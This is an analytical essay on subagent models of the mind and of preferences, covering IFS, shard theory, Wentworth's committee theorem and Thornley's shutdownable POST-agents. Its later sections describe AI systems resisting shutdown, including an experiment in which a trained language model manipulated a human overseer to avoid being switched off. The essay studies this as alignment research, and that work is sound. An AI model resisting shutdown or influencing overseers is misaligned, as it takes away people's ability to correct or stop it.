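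The evidence for reconsolidation is strongest in animals. In 2000, Karim Nader and colleagues taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. A day later they played the tone again and injected the rats' amygdalas, brain regions important for fear, with a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The rats then showed much less fear of the tone. The drug had no such effect in rats that hadn't heard the tone again, which suggests that recalling the memory had made it vulnerable.

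The human evidence is mixed. Daniela Schiller and colleagues taught people to fear coloured squares by pairing the squares with mild shocks. They reported in 2010 that the fear did not return in people who were reminded of it and, ten minutes later, shown the squares repeatedly without shocks. It did return in people who had no reminder, or who waited six hours after it. Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues re-examined the data in 2020 and could not confirm the result once they included participants the original team had left out. Their own preregistered replication found no lasting benefit from the reminder. Other laboratories have reported both successes and failures.

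Clinicians have made much broader claims. Lane, Ryan and colleagues proposed in *Memory reconsolidation, emotional arousal, and the process of change in psychotherapy* that different therapies all work by adding new emotional experiences to old memories while those memories are open to change. This is plausible, but a day-old fear of a coloured square is very different from a belief about confidence that Richard had held since childhood. No one measured whether his old memory had changed or whether he had learned something new that outweighed it. Ecker and his co-authors infer that the old memory itself has changed when the improvement is this complete and effortless. Richard's improvement fits that reading, but a single case with no comparison can't establish it.

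### The dispute with pjeby

An IFS session can feel like strong evidence that parts are real. In *What Is Going On In IFS?*, Scott Alexander describes a client whose unconscious presents the part that sabotages her relationships as a snake called Sabby. She is supposed to discover the snake rather than make it up, and to learn from it whether it accepts a bargain. Its answer may well surprise her, but people are also surprised by what characters in their dreams say, and few conclude that those characters are independent agents.

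The most detailed objection to parts came from pjeby, in comments on Sotala's robot post. pjeby argued that dividing a person into smaller agents explains little, because agency is what needs explaining, and that ordinary reinforcement accounts for the same behavior. People learn to do whatever keeps a very painful experience out of mind, which may be denial, distraction, or a long-term plan such as becoming so perfect that nobody will ever reject them again. The painful experience corresponds to the exile in IFS, the distraction to a firefighter, and the plan to a manager. Adding parts to this account introduces entities it doesn't need. Saying that "a subagent tries to prevent something" also leaves the trying unexplained, including when it starts and how the subagent knows what to try.

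Sotala answered that his robot is made of simple learners that repeat whatever has worked, not miniature people. This explains what it means for a manager to "try" to do something, since the manager that votes for cooking dinner does so only because such votes have quieted the fear model before. It also means that reinforcement explains the behavior, which Sotala accepts. Like Dennett, he calls something an agent when that description is useful, and he grants that the mechanical description gives the same predictions. He compares a person to a parliament, which we can treat as a single agent for many purposes, though forecasting a close vote requires knowing what the members want and which deals they have made. Distinguishing managers from firefighters is also useful because the two often conflict, as managers dread the loss of control that a firefighter's remedies bring.

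In reply, pjeby said that reinforcement theory also predicts such contradictions, because an immediate reward can outweigh a larger but later harm, and nothing in the brain checks all of a person's habits for consistency. Talk of goals also misleads people about what a mechanism will do. Someone who thinks a thermostat wants the house to be warm will be confused when an ice cube placed under it turns on the heating in a warm house. The example is weaker than it looks, because the ice makes the sensor read cold, and a thermostat that wanted a warm house and "believed" it was cold should also turn on the heat. Still, people easily forget how little a thermostat knows, and they forget this even more easily about a part of the mind that seems to talk.

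pjeby proposed replacing parts with a few general mechanisms that evolution built, such as punishing, protesting, and seeking care by showing distress. Each person learns the triggers for these "mental muscles". The triggers can change, but the muscles can't be removed or taught another job. As evidence, pjeby noted that an inner critical voice often loses its force if you imagine it saying the same words in a squeaky or seductive tone. A triggered memory might lose its force this way, but an agent that wanted to criticise would presumably keep criticising.

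An example from pjeby's own life shows how the approach works without parts. As a child, pjeby was yelled at for being too relaxed about something important, and learned that taking a task seriously meant being stressed about it. Reassurance and self-compassion didn't help, because being calm broke the rule. It helped to question the rule and then imagine a mother who didn't believe it and just asked for an hour's work each day before dinner. Long-term goals immediately felt different. Treating the stress as a manager and persuading it to relax would have left the rule in place.

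In IFS, a protector can give up its old role and take on a new one, while pjeby's mechanisms never change their function. This difference is hard to check, because a person who stops criticising themselves looks the same under either account. A better test would be to see what happens when something blocks a protector's usual tactic. A strategic agent should quickly come up with a new tactic that fits the obstacle, while a learned response should recur or be replaced by others that worked before. Sotala's simple learners would behave in the second way, so his robot is closer to pjeby's view than to a literal reading of IFS.

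Sotala later moved further in this direction. In *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022), he writes that parts are more than a metaphor but are not "full-blown subminds". He describes them as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times. An IFS book describes a client with a "confuser" part that distracts them from unpleasant thoughts. Sotala suggests that the client once happened to become confused while uncomfortable, the discomfort went away, and the brain learned to produce confusion whenever similar discomfort arose. If this first happened when the client was six, the brain may have stored other feelings from that time along with it, so it would be partly accurate to describe the part as a six-year-old. On LessWrong's tag page for subagents, Sotala also allows that parts may be sets of beliefs that a single system uses one at a time.

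Sotala still recommends treating parts as if they were people, because caring about a part as a lonely six-year-old brings an experience of being cared for into a memory of loneliness. According to pjeby, the compassion works for the same reason, by contradicting the memory, but someone could also supply that contradiction directly. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which description helps people more, and Sotala's own practice doesn't settle it. A few days after calling IFS the best overall method he had found, he wondered whether he had been doing Ecker and Hulley's Coherence Therapy all along, since his parts had never seemed much like people.

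### Shards

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out on LessWrong in 2022, reaches a similar picture through machine learning. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts. Suppose a baby accidentally gets some juice into its mouth and the sweetness triggers a reward. The reward strengthens whatever in the brain led to that moment, perhaps a tendency to grab a pouch in view. As the child learns more about the world, this tendency can grow into an influence that favors plans leading to juice, such as walking to the fridge. It is inactive when nothing brings juice to mind.

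Like Sotala's clusters, shards are learned, depend on context, and compete to affect what a person does. But his protectors exist to avoid pain, whereas most shards concern ordinary things like juice or friends. Shard theory also doesn't require a global workspace or give shards an age or voice. Pope and Turner attribute less to evolution than pjeby does. They assume that genes supply fairly simple reward circuits and that learning produces most of the rest, while pjeby thinks evolution built the machinery for punishing and protesting and that people learn only what triggers it.

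Researchers can look for shards in artificial networks more directly than in brains. Ulisse Mini, Turner and others (2023) studied a network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. Eleven channels in the network tracked the cheese's position, and the researchers could partly control where the mouse went by editing them. This shows that training can produce several context-dependent goals in one small network. Whether human wants have the same structure is still a guess.

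### What an AI would have to learn

Sotala had AI alignment in mind from the beginning of his sequence. In *Sequence introduction* he suggests that people's values are spread across many models of the world, which belong to subagents with different priorities. He thinks these values mostly concern clusters of experience that the brain has classed as good or bad. For example, someone may use their understanding of other people to get into situations where they have felt loved before, but that understanding is only a tool for predicting how to feel loved again.

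This makes it harder for an AI to learn what a person wants by watching what they do. An AI that watched Maud only in the evening would conclude that she wants to get up at six, and one that watched her only at six would conclude that she doesn't. One of Sotala's readers saw an advantage in his model, because several simple utility functions might be easier to learn than a single complicated one. But the AI would also need to know how to combine them. If it copied the weights that the brain already uses, protectors would win most of their disputes. For his own decisions, Sotala prefers to look for principles that all his subagents can broadly accept.

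An AI that observed Richard in meetings before his therapy would have seen a strong and consistent preference for keeping quiet, and it might have helped him do so. But that preference depended on a false belief about how people would react, and he didn't miss it when it was gone. On pjeby's view, his silence came from a faulty rule, and the AI should not have counted it as a value at all. On Sotala's view, the silence served a real concern, which was to avoid being hated, and the AI should have respected that concern while looking for a better way to meet it. In either case, the AI would have needed to know why Richard kept quiet, and it could not have learned that from his behavior alone.

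## Agents with incomplete preferences as committees

Wentworth came to subagents from economics. He wanted to know what utility function financial markets maximize and concluded that they don't have one. He extended the argument beyond markets in *Why Subagents?* (2019), where a subagent is a member of a formal committee.

### From acyclic preferences to a committee

People who describe a system as a utility maximizer often rely on the coherence argument that a system either acts as if it maximizes some utility function or wastes resources. The usual example is someone with a cycle of preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, with less money. Wentworth accepts this but points out that it rules out only cycles, not missing preferences.

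His example is an agent choosing pizza. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best. Between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, it keeps whichever it has. Nobody can take its money by offering to swap one for the other, because it refuses both trades.

The agent has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, but giving each pizza a single number can suggest one. If we give cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3, the agent seems to prefer mushroom to pepperoni, and if we swap the 1 and the 2, it seems to prefer pepperoni. Wentworth uses a committee instead. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, and the pizza changes only if neither member is worse off. If we write the pepperoni member's utility first, cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both (1, 1). A move from pepperoni to mushroom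 lowers the first number, so the first member vetoes it.

The same method works for any finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The committee has one member for each complete ranking that agrees with the agent's preferences. All the members therefore share every preference the agent has, but where the agent has no preference between A and B, some members rank A higher and others rank B higher, so the committee refuses to move either way. This usually produces more members than necessary. Mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number the order dimension of the preferences, and for the four pizzas it is two. With ten possible toppings there are 1,024 pizzas, and an agent who accepts a new pizza only if it keeps every topping already there needs ten members. With infinitely many options, the committee may have to be infinite.

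Wentworth left out uncertainty, which he called "a wide-open problem", but economists had already solved much of it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a similar result for lotteries in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004). They kept two standard assumptions, that preferences have no sudden jumps and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes which is better. The agent then has a set of utility functions, and it considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected value. Nau extended this in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) to agents whose probabilities may also be indefinite. Some of the resulting committee members value the same prize differently depending on how the world turns out, so their beliefs and desires can't always be separated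 neatly.

### Hidden state and markets

Some preferences depend on history. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. We can remove the apparent inconsistency by splitting New York into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia". The traveller can't move directly between these two states, and so has no preference between them. The preferences are now incomplete but contain no cycle, and a committee can represent them.

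Markets work the same way, with the division of wealth among traders as the hidden state. If prices return to an earlier level after wealth has shifted between traders, the market as a whole will hold different assets than it did before. The market has no preference between the two divisions of wealth, because the traders who would lose from a change would never agree to it. Economists say such a market lacks a representative agent.

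The splitting needs a limit, which the post doesn't give. If every difference in history creates a new state, someone who pays to go round in circles never returns to the same state, and so never completes a cycle. The argument is convincing only if we can say independently which parts of a system's history still affect it.

### Does the theorem support Sotala's model?

Wentworth thought his argument offered "a theoretical basis" for the idea that people contain negotiating subagents. Human choices depend heavily on history, so he proposed that they approximate the choices of a committee. He also bet that a complete scan of a brain's connections would more likely reveal several optimizers than one.

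The theorem doesn't support that bet, because very different committees can make the same choices. The pizza agent's committee could have one member who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushrooms. Or both members could like both toppings, with one slightly favoring pepperoni and the other mushrooms. Both committees would accept and refuse the same swaps, so we couldn't tell from the agent's choices which of them, if either, it contained.

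The two models also differ in how decisions are made. Sotala's subagents outvote one another, while any member of Wentworth's committee can block a change. One reader of the 2019 post raised this difference, and another replied that unanimity need not be literal, since some subagents may be strong enough to block a particular decision. The protectors in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* can block the default planner in this way, but the planner can't block them, though it could on Wentworth's committee.

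If Maud's mind required unanimity, the part of her that likes sleeping in would have vetoed the early alarm, and she would have kept her usual hours. Instead she sets the alarm and then sleeps in anyway. A veto committee explains why people stick with what they have, but akrasia involves changing course and then changing back. Wentworth's theorem also assumes that preferences are consistent, while Sotala set out to explain people who act against their own plans. The theorem therefore gives his model very little support.

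### The retraction

Wentworth later withdrew part of his argument. The alignment researcher Nate Soares had challenged it in a conversation that he wrote up as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell then gave their version of the objection, which is that a veto committee never accepts a sure loss but can miss gains that all its members want.

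They illustrate this with two members named after themselves, who have to share a pizza:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. Suppose 25% of the time they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and 75% of the time they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes the anchovy and David vetoes the pepperoni, so they never trade. On average, David gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5, and John gets 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25.

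If both give up their vetoes, John's average rises to 2.5 but David's falls to 2.25, so David won't agree. They can fix this with a random draw in which John always waives his veto and David waives his with probability 1/3. They still get anchovy 75% of the time, but the other 25% of the time they get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which raises each one's average by 0.25.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers B to A but can't rank some third option C against either. They first have the agent accept every trade from A to C and from C to B. If C then turns up less often than before, they lower the probability of trading it away until it is as frequent as it was. If C turns up more often, they lower the probability of trading for it instead. The agent ends up with B more often, A less often, and C as often as before. The job-seeker who can't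 compare nursing with translating, with or without a $1 bonus, has preferences of this kind. If no such trio exists, the options fall into ranked groups, and a utility function can describe the agent's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them.

The contract benefits both John and David only if they sign it before they know which pizza they will start with. Once they are holding mushroom, John has no reason to accept anchovy. They must also agree about how likely each offer is, and any trade the contract relies on must have some chance of occurring. One commenter added that bargaining can fail when people have private information, even if a deal would help everyone. Another described two people on a desert island awaiting a boat with room for one, where neither would agree to stay behind.

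These limits apply to minds too. Sotala's subagents have no access to one another, and Maud's selves at different hours never meet, so it is unclear how either group could make an agreement. If they could, the retraction suggests that they would gradually come to act as a single agent.

### Thornley's reply

Wentworth returned to the subject because Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, had proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems safe to switch off. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argued that the missed gains come from the veto rule. An agent with the same preferences could instead follow what he calls the Caprice Rule. The agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

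Suppose the agent has mushroom and knows that if it accepts anchovy, it can then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. A veto committee keeps the mushroom, but the Caprice Rule forbids this because both members prefer pepperoni. Under the rule, the agent takes the anchovy and then either keeps it or swaps it. It avoids the dominated strategy and still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. The rule also handles the 25% and 75% case if the agent can plan in advance and randomize, since refusing every trade is worse for both members than the contract with probability 1/3.

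Thornley posed a dilemma for anyone who thinks missed gains will lead agents to complete their preferences. A far-sighted agent can follow the Caprice Rule, so it has no reason to complete them. A short-sighted agent may miss the pepperoni, but it has no reason to change either, because it doesn't know that pepperoni was available.

Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley replied that such an agent can treat each choice as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance of a later pepperoni offer, accepting anchovy means accepting some mixture of anchovy and pepperoni. The agent may have no preference between that mixture and mushroom, in which case neither choice is dominated. The dilemma leaves out the case where a far-sighted designer or training process shapes a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that a designer might complete the agent's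 preferences for it, but designers who want incomplete preferences can aim for those instead.

A drawback of the rule is that it makes the agent's choices depend on its past. If the agent has given up pepperoni for anchovy, it must later refuse to swap the anchovy for mushroom, since it could have had pepperoni. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that the pepperoni should no longer matter because it is no longer available. Of the remaining options, mushroom is no worse than anchovy. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that people building an AI only need it to be able to make a plan and stick to it, whether or not philosophers call this rational. That is a good answer for an engineer, but it doesn't show that a rational person would follow the rule.

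A commenter raised a different objection, that after refusing the mushroom, the agent behaves as though it preferred anchovy to mushroom, and further choices will add more such preferences until the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley agreed that this can happen, but only after the agent has faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. He also conceded that such an agent may be indifferent to completing its preferences, in which case nothing in those preferences would stop it.

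### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen addressed both questions formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His agent follows Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule similar to Thornley's. At each point, it considers the plans its preferences still allow and picks any that none of the others strictly beat at an earlier point.

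Petersen proved that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards from the end of a finite decision tree avoids dominated strategies, even under uncertainty. The agent must have precise probabilities, and its preferences must contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, but they can be incomplete. This refutes the claim that only utility maximizers avoid dominated strategies.

His results on completion over time are more limited. He uses "trammelling" for the shrinking of an agent's permissible options as it makes more choices. For agents that know what choices lie ahead, he gives a conceptual argument that trammelling doesn't occur. For agents that meet choices they had never considered, he has proofs, but only for decision trees without chance events. If the unforeseen choices involve no new options, trammelling doesn't occur. If they do involve new options, some trammelling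 can occur, but the agent can always choose among at least as many options as there are comparability classes. The agent can rank options within a comparability class but never across classes.

This bound requires comparability to be transitive: if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. John and David's pizza preferences don't meet this condition. They can compare anchovy with plain cheese, which both like least, and cheese with pepperoni, but not anchovy with pepperoni. Most human preferences probably don't meet it either. Someone who can't compare nursing with translating would still prefer translating if it paid enough. That better-paid translating job is comparable to both original jobs, although they aren't comparable to each other. Thornley's proposal for AI avoids this problem because options the agent can't compare remain incomparable however good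 or bad they become.

### Agents that don't mind when they are shut down

An AI with complete preferences will nearly always have some preference about when people shut it down. Even if it is exactly indifferent between an early and a late shutdown, a slight improvement to either will make it prefer that one, and it may then resist shutdown or seek it. If an agent instead has a preference gap between the two, a slight improvement to either doesn't create a preference. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between equally long "trajectories", or possible lives of the agent. He calls these POST-agents, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". Wentworth has pictured such an agent as a committee with one member for each possible shutdown time, each caring only about what happens if shutdown comes at that time.

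Thornley's agents choose at random when they lack a preference, whereas Wentworth's committee keeps what it has. Thornley argues that a POST-agent still wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent never treats any shutdown time as impossible, and so resisting can only change the odds. An agent with no preference among shutdown times shouldn't use resources to make one more likely, just as someone with no preference among the flavors on an ice cream wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

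He illustrates this with an AI that only wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and then has a 10% chance of staying on to make two more. If it resists, it gives up the first paperclip but raises that chance to 90%. An ordinary maximizer resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips that way and only 1.2 otherwise. The POST-agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown yields one paperclip rather than none if shutdown comes early, and three rather than two if it comes late, so the agent allows it. If resisting didn't mean giving up a paperclip, the two options would tie.

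Petersen's theorem removes one reason for an agent with incomplete preferences to complete them. Wentworth objected that under Petersen's rule, as he understood it, an agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete. It might, for example, commit to a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen replied that if the agent regards several shutdown times as equally acceptable when it plans, it has no reason to make any of them likelier. Thornley's other conditions are supposed to provide the remaining safeguards, but Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent would behave under all of them together.

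Cullen, Garland and colleagues, working with Thornley, tested the training method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). They rewarded agents less for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and kept them from remembering their earlier choices, so the agents had to vary the length at random. In small grid worlds, the agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. On grids they had not seen, the agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing short and long runs equally often. Conventionally trained agents scored 0. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, chose the best short run in 564 of 1,000 test prompts and the best long run in the other 436.

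The trained agents also scored well on usefulness, but the score counts only the coins available in a run of the length the agent chose, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes. An agent can therefore get full marks by ending the run early with a small coin.

The most relevant test gave the language model a chance to avoid shutdown by influencing a human overseer. The conventionally trained model did so on 91 of 100 prompts and the POST-trained one on 47. That is a large drop, but under Thornley's theory a neutral agent should never influence the overseer when the alternative is better for each run length, as it was here. The POST-trained model's behavior looks more like the coin toss he hoped to avoid. It was trained only on choices between definite run lengths, and Cullen and colleagues leave systematic tests with uncertain lengths to future work.

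### Which contract to choose

If a committee does give up its vetoes, it still has to choose among many contracts. Suppose that John always waives his veto and David waives his with probability q. Compared with never trading, their average gains are

David: 0.5 − 0.75q

John: 1.5q − 0.25.

Both gain if q is anywhere between 1/6 and 2/3. David wants it as low as possible and John as high as possible.

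One approach is to maximize the sum of their utilities. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports weighted sums of this kind, but Johannes Treutlein points out that it doesn't determine how to compare one person's utility with another's. With equal weights, David should always waive his veto, though this leaves him worse off than having no contract. Multiplying all of David's utilities by ten doesn't change his preferences, but maximizing the sum then requires him never to waive his veto, and John loses.

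The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximize the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. Nash showed that this is the only solution that wastes no possible gain, treats bargainers in identical positions alike, doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utilities, and doesn't change when options that nobody chose are removed. For John and David, the product is largest when q is 5/12. David then gains 0.1875 and John gains 0.375, and each gets half of the most he could gain without making the other worse off.

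Scott Garrabrant reaches the same kind of bargain in his writings on "geometric rationality" (2022), where he recommends geometric averages in many places where people normally use arithmetic ones. If you had an equal chance of turning out to be David or John, the geometric average of their gains would be the square root of the product, so maximizing it also gives 5/12. This average is zero if either man gains nothing, so no gain for John, however large, can make up for leaving David with nothing.

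But a committee that bargains this way is not an expected utility maximizer. If David is certain to waive his veto, he loses, and if he is certain to keep it while John waives his, John loses. Only a random mixture of the two benefits both, so the committee strictly prefers the mixture to either certainty. An expected utility maximizer can't have this preference, because the value of a mixture always lies between the values of its outcomes. A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* asked whether contracts that complete a committee's preferences must violate expected utility in this way instead, and nobody in the discussion settled the question.
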